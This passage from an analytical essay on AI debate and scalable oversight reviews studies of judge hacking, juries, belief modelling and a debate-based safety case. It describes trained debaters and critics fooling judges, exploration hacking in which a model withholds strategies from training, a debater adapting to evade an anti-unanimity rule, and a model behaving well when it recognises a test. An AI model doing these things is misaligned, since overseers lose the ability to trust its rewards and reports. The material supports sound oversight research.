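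It isn't clear why hacking was worse here than in the experiments at Google DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The length limit may also have mattered, since Wells and colleagues let their critic write up to 768 tokens per turn (very roughly 575 words), almost four times the longest limit in the Google DeepMind experiments.

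Wells and colleagues also describe what they expected beforehand, which few other debate experiments do. They expected training on true answers to work best, debate second and consultancy worst, and the weaker judge's results matched this. They suspected that a consultant might exploit the judge's biases and expected many versions of debate to fail in some way, but they don't report having predicted the back-stab. Yet the critic's incentive was visible in the rules, and debate's inventors had recognised in 2018 that nobody can answer the last speaker. Designers can apparently know about a general weakness and still not foresee the strategy that exploits it.

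The evidence is somewhat mixed on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the proposer and critic must train together. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a frozen critic may do better than a trained one, and Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic. If a frozen critic is enough, designers could avoid most of the critic's hacking by not training it. But the proposer might eventually learn which errors a frozen critic misses.

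### Judge capability or the capability gap

A designer choosing a judge would like to know how long it will withstand training. This may depend on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy, or on the judge's ability alone. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations by training small models on school maths problems with a range of frozen judges and no critic.

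Wang measured each judge's ability before training by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Hacking was measured by the fooled fraction,

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts later. If a judge goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60%, h is 0.5. The results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which began with an accuracy of 33%, were as follows:

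| Judge | AUC before training | Steps until h reached 0.3 | Later level of h | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |

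Better judges were generally fooled less deeply. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the correlation between AUC and the later level of h was −0.69. Judge size didn't reliably predict resistance across model families, since the 7B Qwen judge resisted being fooled far better than the OLMo judge of the same size.

The gap theory did badly in the comparisons Wang had specified in advance. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over a 1.5B policy, so under the theory it should have lasted at least as long. Instead, h reached 0.5 after roughly 26 steps with the 3B judge, compared with 90 with the 7B judge. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two theories statistically. Most of the judges were also stronger than the policies, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges weaker than the policies. The only judge smaller than its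 policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

Wang also tried to predict hacking from measurements made before training. Wang screened eight candidate measures on earlier runs and committed to the best one before testing it on three new judges. The test was inconclusive and didn't show that the chosen measure was better than AUC. So a designer can reduce the risk by choosing a better judge, but can't yet predict very precisely when that judge will fail.

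The wrong answers that judges accepted often looked ordinary. In one case, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Every earlier step was right, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

### Whether the results carry over to people

People can check a sum, but someone reading hundreds of fluent solutions might also miss an error in the last line. They would probably notice a solution that contains a fake verdict from the judge. Long critiques are more worrying, because the persuasion experiments suggested that people respond more to the number of factual claims than to their accuracy. A critic could plausibly sway a human judge through length too.

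Older evidence also suggests that people are vulnerable to trained systems. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), which Kenton and colleagues cite, showed that training on human feedback can produce answers that are convincing but factually wrong. That training didn't involve debate, so the result doesn't show whether an opponent would have protected the human judges.

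AI judges don't seem to judge much like people. *Debatable Intelligence*, by Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, compared the two on more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's judgments in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from people's. Debate also affected people and models differently in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Both findings make it risky to estimate human accuracy from an AI judge's accuracy.

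Some differences between people and AI judges probably favour people. A frozen judge reacts to the thousandth emphatic critique the same way as to the first, while a person would learn to discount critics who find a catastrophic flaw in everything. Different people also make different mistakes, so a debater facing many judges can exploit only the biases they share. But people get tired, and the gap between a person and a superhuman system could produce failures that don't appear between two similar models.

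AI systems trained against a fixed human judge would probably also learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, because this requires only that such errors exist and affect the reward. The particular tricks and the speed of hacking are much less likely to be the same as with AI judges. Researchers could test the tricks with fairly little work by showing people debates from before and after training against an AI judge. At the pace of the COVID-19 sessions, judging 500 debates would take about 92 hours. If people were less accurate on the later debates, at least some of the tricks would work on them too. Even if they weren't, a system trained on human verdicts could still learn to exploit other weaknesses.

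## Designs that ask less foresight of people

Designers have often failed to predict which of a judge's errors a trained system would exploit, but better rules can partly make up for a poor judge. In the maths experiments of Kenton and colleagues, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made her nearly as accurate with the weakened judge as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. Other researchers have proposed bigger changes, such as replacing the single judge with a jury, interpreting feedback using a model of what the evaluator believed, or training AI systems to search for strategies that people have missed.

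### Juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to judge hacking and argue that juries could be one. According to Carro and colleagues, who tested parts of the proposal, the argument is that a diverse jury may be harder to exploit than a single judge, but it has to hold up on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why this matters. If n judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

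P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum covers every k greater than n/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n.

| Chance that each judge is right | 3 judges | 7 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 2% |

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A developer who tests juries on random questions will find that one judge is right 58% of the time, three judges 62% and seven judges 67%. The developer will probably decide that bigger juries are safer. But a debater who can always steer the debate to a question from the difficult tenth will beat one judge 60% of the time, three judges 65% and seven judges 71%.

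Weighting the votes doesn't solve this problem. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2022) notes that there is an optimal weighting if the designer knows how accurate each reviewer is. The standard weight for a judge who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). This is negative for a judge who is right 40% of the time, so the designer should count that judge's vote for the other side. But the designer would have to know which questions mislead the judges, and would then have little need for a jury.

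Diversity makes it harder to find a question that misleads most of the jury. In the debate about 1,024 numbers, Alice could always win because the judge misread ten entries. With three judges who each misread ten entries in unrelated places, she needs an entry that at least two of them misread, and only about a quarter of such juries have one. With seven judges, she needs an entry that at least four misread, and only about one jury in 3,000 has one. But if the errors come from a printing fault that misleads every reader, all seven judges misread the same ten entries and Alice can always win, as before.

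A larger jury helps only if its members have different blind spots, and people share many of theirs. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, which adding judges is unlikely to remove. Kovařík and Carey warned in 2019 that debaters might find a "bug" in the human judge, or resort to bribes and threats. A threat the debater can't carry out can still work if the judge believes it, and most jurors would presumably fear the same things.

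### How much juries have helped so far

AI models seem to share many errors. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models mark answers to maths, science and general questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in front of them. They then tried every possible jury of three from the five best judges, each of which was right about 89% of the time. Majority voting added only 0.06% to accuracy. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, it would have raised accuracy to about 97%. All five judges came from two families of models, so a more varied jury might have done better.

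Carro and colleagues also compared panels of identical AI judges with mixed panels, again assigning each judge a true or false belief. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, which would have been closer to the mathematical case for juries.

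Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges held the true belief. These panels were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% after it.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open four questions about jury design: the calibration of judges' confidence, the diversity of the jury, deliberation, and juries that mix people with AI systems. For human judges, confidence-weighted voting has given the best result so far, while discussion hasn't measurably helped, with or without AI models taking part. AISI also lists confidence weighting as an open problem, and distinguishes between giving less weight to a person's less confident choices and to people whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they're right. None of these results shows how a jury would do against a debater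 who looks for its weaknesses.

A single judge who sees different evidence each time may provide some of the benefit of a jury. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* found that debate did only slightly better on an image task than an ensemble that combined one judge's verdicts on random parts of the picture. Debate held up against more capable agents when consultancy didn't, but the opponent seemed mostly to make the judge harder to exploit and to do little of the step-by-step refutation that the theory describes.

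### When a unanimous verdict is suspicious

If a trick works on every judge, the verdict will be unanimous. *When Consensus Acquits* studies courts that someone may have captured, so that the judges' votes are no longer independent evidence. In such courts, more votes to convict don't always mean that the defendant is more likely to be guilty. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, had a rule that reflects this, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal.

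The same reasoning can apply to AI oversight. Suppose seven independent judges are each right 80% of the time, except when an answer contains a trick that makes all of them accept it. Half of the answers are wrong, and one in ten of the wrong answers contains the trick. An answer that exactly six judges accept is right 99.9% of the time, but an answer that all seven accept is right only 68% of the time. A designer can therefore treat unanimity as a warning without knowing what the trick is.

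If developers reject unanimous verdicts, a system trained under that rule could adapt to it. A debater that can reliably persuade every judge might learn to leave one unconvinced.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Juries are meant to produce better verdicts, whereas Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, accept that the feedback will sometimes be wrong and try to draw correct conclusions from it anyway.

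In one example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched it on video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the approval as evidence that people liked grasping, and rewarded actual grasps in later training.

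Lang and Forré describe behaviour in terms of features, which are properties the evaluator cares about, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. A behaviour x really has each feature i to some degree λᵢ(x), and the evaluator places a value Rᵢ on the feature. The true value of the behaviour is

G(x) = Σ λᵢ(x) Rᵢ.

The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that each feature is present to the degree bᵢ(o). The evaluator's feedback is therefore

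F(o) = Σ bᵢ(o) Rᵢ.

Both formulas contain the same values Rᵢ. If the developers know the features, the evaluator's beliefs and the feedback, they can try to solve the second formula for these values and put them into the first. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong even if nothing is hidden. For example, someone may read every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct.

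Suppose a grasp is worth g = 10 to the evaluator and a miss is worth m = −10. On seeing a real grasp, the evaluator is 90% sure that it was a grasp and gives a rating of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. On seeing a miss that looks like a grasp, the evaluator is 80% sure that it was a grasp and gives a rating of 6. A system trained directly on the ratings would learn that a miss is nearly as good as a grasp, and missing is probably much easier. But developers who know the evaluator's beliefs can write

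0.9g + 0.1m = 8

0.8g + 0.2m = 6,

and the only solution is g = 10 and m = −10.

### When the true values can be recovered

This works only because the two videos gave the evaluator different beliefs. If the evaluator had been 80% sure of a grasp both times, both ratings would have been 6 and the developers would have had only one equation, 0.8g + 0.2m = 6. Values of 10 for a grasp and −10 for a miss would satisfy it, but so would 6 for both. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the uncertainty that remains about the true values of behaviour.

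A belief model is complete when it leaves no ambiguity, which is guaranteed if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the beliefs that the evaluator forms across the observations. Developers can sometimes make a model complete by adding an observation, such as a simulation made for the purpose. If a second camera clearly showed that the hand had missed, the evaluator would rate that video −10. Together with the rating of 6, this would give the right value for a grasp. Prior knowledge about people's values can also help. If the developers knew that a miss was exactly as bad as a grasp was good, the single rating of 6 would be enough.

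The calculation can be very sensitive to mistakes. In the example with two different videos, the value of a miss is nine times the second rating minus eight times the first. If the evaluator carelessly gave the second video an 8 instead of a 6, the developers would conclude that a miss was worth 8.

A wrong belief model can be even worse. Suppose the evaluator is 80% sure that the second video shows a grasp, but the developers think the figure is 95%. They will solve 0.95g + 0.05m = 6 together with the first equation and get g = 4 and m = 44. The system would then learn to miss on purpose, and the ratings would not reveal the error, because the wrong values fit them perfectly.

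Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that an inexact model of those beliefs can replace the true one in the calculation if it is complete and covers the true model. One model covers another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the features that people think in, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

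Including more features makes coverage easier but completeness harder. If a model has 10,000 features that vary independently and the developers know nothing else about the evaluator's values, they need at least 10,000 observations that each add new information about those values.

The method also requires the developers to know the true features of the behaviour they want to reward. In a simulation, they can look up whether the hand is holding the ball. With mathematical proofs, though, they can learn that the evaluator values correctness without learning which proofs are correct. The AI model that supplies the features may be able to identify the correct proofs, but then the developers have to trust it.

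Training makes this harder. Once a system gets its reward from the corrected values, behaviour for which the belief model is wrong can earn a very high reward, and developers face judge hacking again, now with the belief model as the target. They would have to predict what an evaluator would think on seeing behaviour that doesn't exist yet. This may be easier than predicting the behaviour itself, since people in the earlier forecasting experiments were much better at predicting one another than at predicting a language model.

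### Searching for strategies that people missed

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, comes from the alignment team at UK AISI. It sketches a case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

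1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. When both debaters play this well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays this low while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it.
4. An agent that makes so few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

If the first two claims hold, designers don't have to predict any particular strategy. They only need to know that training has found nearly the best strategy and that the rules make that strategy honest. For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, a protocol meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning.

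They see exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it, as the main threat to the first claim. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The training curve would level off, and the developers could wrongly conclude that the model had reached the best possible play.

The developers therefore need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much higher rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. Buhl and colleagues think this may be easier to get than proof that a model isn't scheming, because developers can measure reward. They suggest several ways to look for untried strategies, such as training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would gain, or sampling many answers from a trusted model and checking whether the best ones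 earn more. But they say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and that a strong safety argument based on their sketch isn't currently possible.

### Training one debater against another

One of their suggestions is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, this is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. *Can we trust the judge?* describes a further benefit, that Bob may find flaws in Alice's answers that a human judge would miss. It also proposes building known human biases into the adversarial training, so that the search covers weaknesses in the judge as well.

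Suppose Alice earns 70% of the available reward against the Bob she trained with. The developers freeze her and train Bob for another thousand steps. If her share falls only to 68%, Bob probably hasn't found much better replies. If it falls to 30%, he has found replies that neither debater was using before.

Those replies may not be good. Critics in the debate-training experiments often won with long or emotional attacks, and such attacks would also lower Alice's reward. Somebody has to read Bob's new critiques and decide whether they expose real flaws or just sway the judge. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers can trust the reward. A more thorough search may just find better ways to fool a biased judge.

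Alice's reward could stay at 68% because she has no weaknesses, or because Bob didn't train for long enough or is holding back too. Bob holding back is a serious possibility if he started as a copy of Alice.

This leads to a regress. Bob searches for strategies that people missed, but somebody then has to judge whether his search was thorough. Another AI system could judge that, but somebody would have to check its judgment too.

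Statistics can limit the regress but not end it. If the developers repeat Bob's training 30 times and he never finds a new winning strategy, the next run could still have a one in ten chance of finding one, because 30 runs with that chance would all fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Repeating the same method also gives little evidence about strategies that the method can't reach.

The developers could also estimate how many winning strategies exist by comparing two separate searches, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches. If one search finds 20 winning strategies, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The searches have found 23 different strategies, so about two are still missing. This method assumes that a strategy found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both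 searches use similar models, they will both find the obvious strategies and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate will be too low.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

The safety case also assumes good human input, meaning that people's answers reward correct work reliably enough on the questions they are asked. Irving (2025) tries to weaken this assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He supposes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

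In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on at most a fraction ε of questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

In the debate about 1,024 numbers, suppose every entry is between 0 and 100 and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on ten entries. Alice can no longer defend the false total of 51,260, because Bob will overrule the judge on entry 613. But she can't defend the true total of 51,200 either, because Bob can also overrule a correct reading. She can still defend the claim that the total is at least 50,000, since changing ten entries can lower the true total by at most 1,000. The designer doesn't have to know where the judge's errors are, but can no longer get exact answers.

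The protocol depends heavily on how Bob's fraction is measured. Irving points out that the questions people normally get may be very different from those that trained debaters send them. Since Alice can steer every debate to entry 613, a limit of 1% on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that people will be right about the questions in a debate.

Bob also can't list every question on which he would overrule people. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy about each question, much as in cross-examination. The developers can then give the copy random questions to check that it doesn't overrule people too often. But the copy would have to think through a great deal in advance.

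Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers against which to check people's judgments. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers, which would give a rough estimate of ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second method would set ε based on competitiveness, not safety.

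### Undetected and correlated errors

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, gives reasons to doubt that a certifier could judge well whether a search for hidden strategies was thorough. The paper concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and this seems to be one of them. A mistaken judgement could be dangerous even if the AI systems aren't scheming.

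Training removes the kinds of mistakes reviewers catch, so even if they catch nine out of ten, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the kinds they miss. A second review by similar people would then find very little, and the certifier could easily take this as a sign of quality.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to check for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and behave well because of it. The mistake is simple to fix once somebody notices it.

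A certifier can combine results badly even if each one is sound. If ten pieces of evidence that a system is safe each have an independent 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, such as that the debaters weren't holding back, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because copies of a model share their training, and they expect the large volume of results to make the connections harder to see.

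This problem also affects the safety case sketch. Developers would use the agent's research paper only if it passed all of several debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, only one false paper in 100,000 would pass five debates. But a paper that exploits an error common to all the debates could pass five of them almost as easily as one.

A jury of experts doesn't necessarily help. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and asking more of them wouldn't have corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues note that correcting it took experiments and a new theory. A certifier may not have the results of an equivalent experiment before the system is in use.

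### What people still have to foresee

All three designs let people stop predicting particular strategies, but they leave different predictions to be made:

| Design | What people still have to foresee | Who has to foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | Which errors most of its members will share | Designer |
| Belief model | What an evaluator will think on seeing new behaviour | Designer |
| Search for missed strategies | What a longer or different search would have found | Certifier |

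Shared errors are probably the easiest of these to study. Researchers can give many people the same questions with known answers and look for the ones that most people get wrong. Testing a belief model takes more work, because researchers have to ask evaluators what they think happened as well as whether they approve. Both are studies of people, whose errors are likely to change more slowly than the behaviour of new AI systems.

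The thoroughness of a search is harder to study, because the strategies it misses don't appear in the data. Developers could plant strategies by training a model to hold them back, then check whether the search finds them. Buhl and colleagues' suggestions include experiments of this general kind. A search that finds 19 out of 20 planted strategies is better than one that finds five, but the test covers only strategies that people have already thought of.
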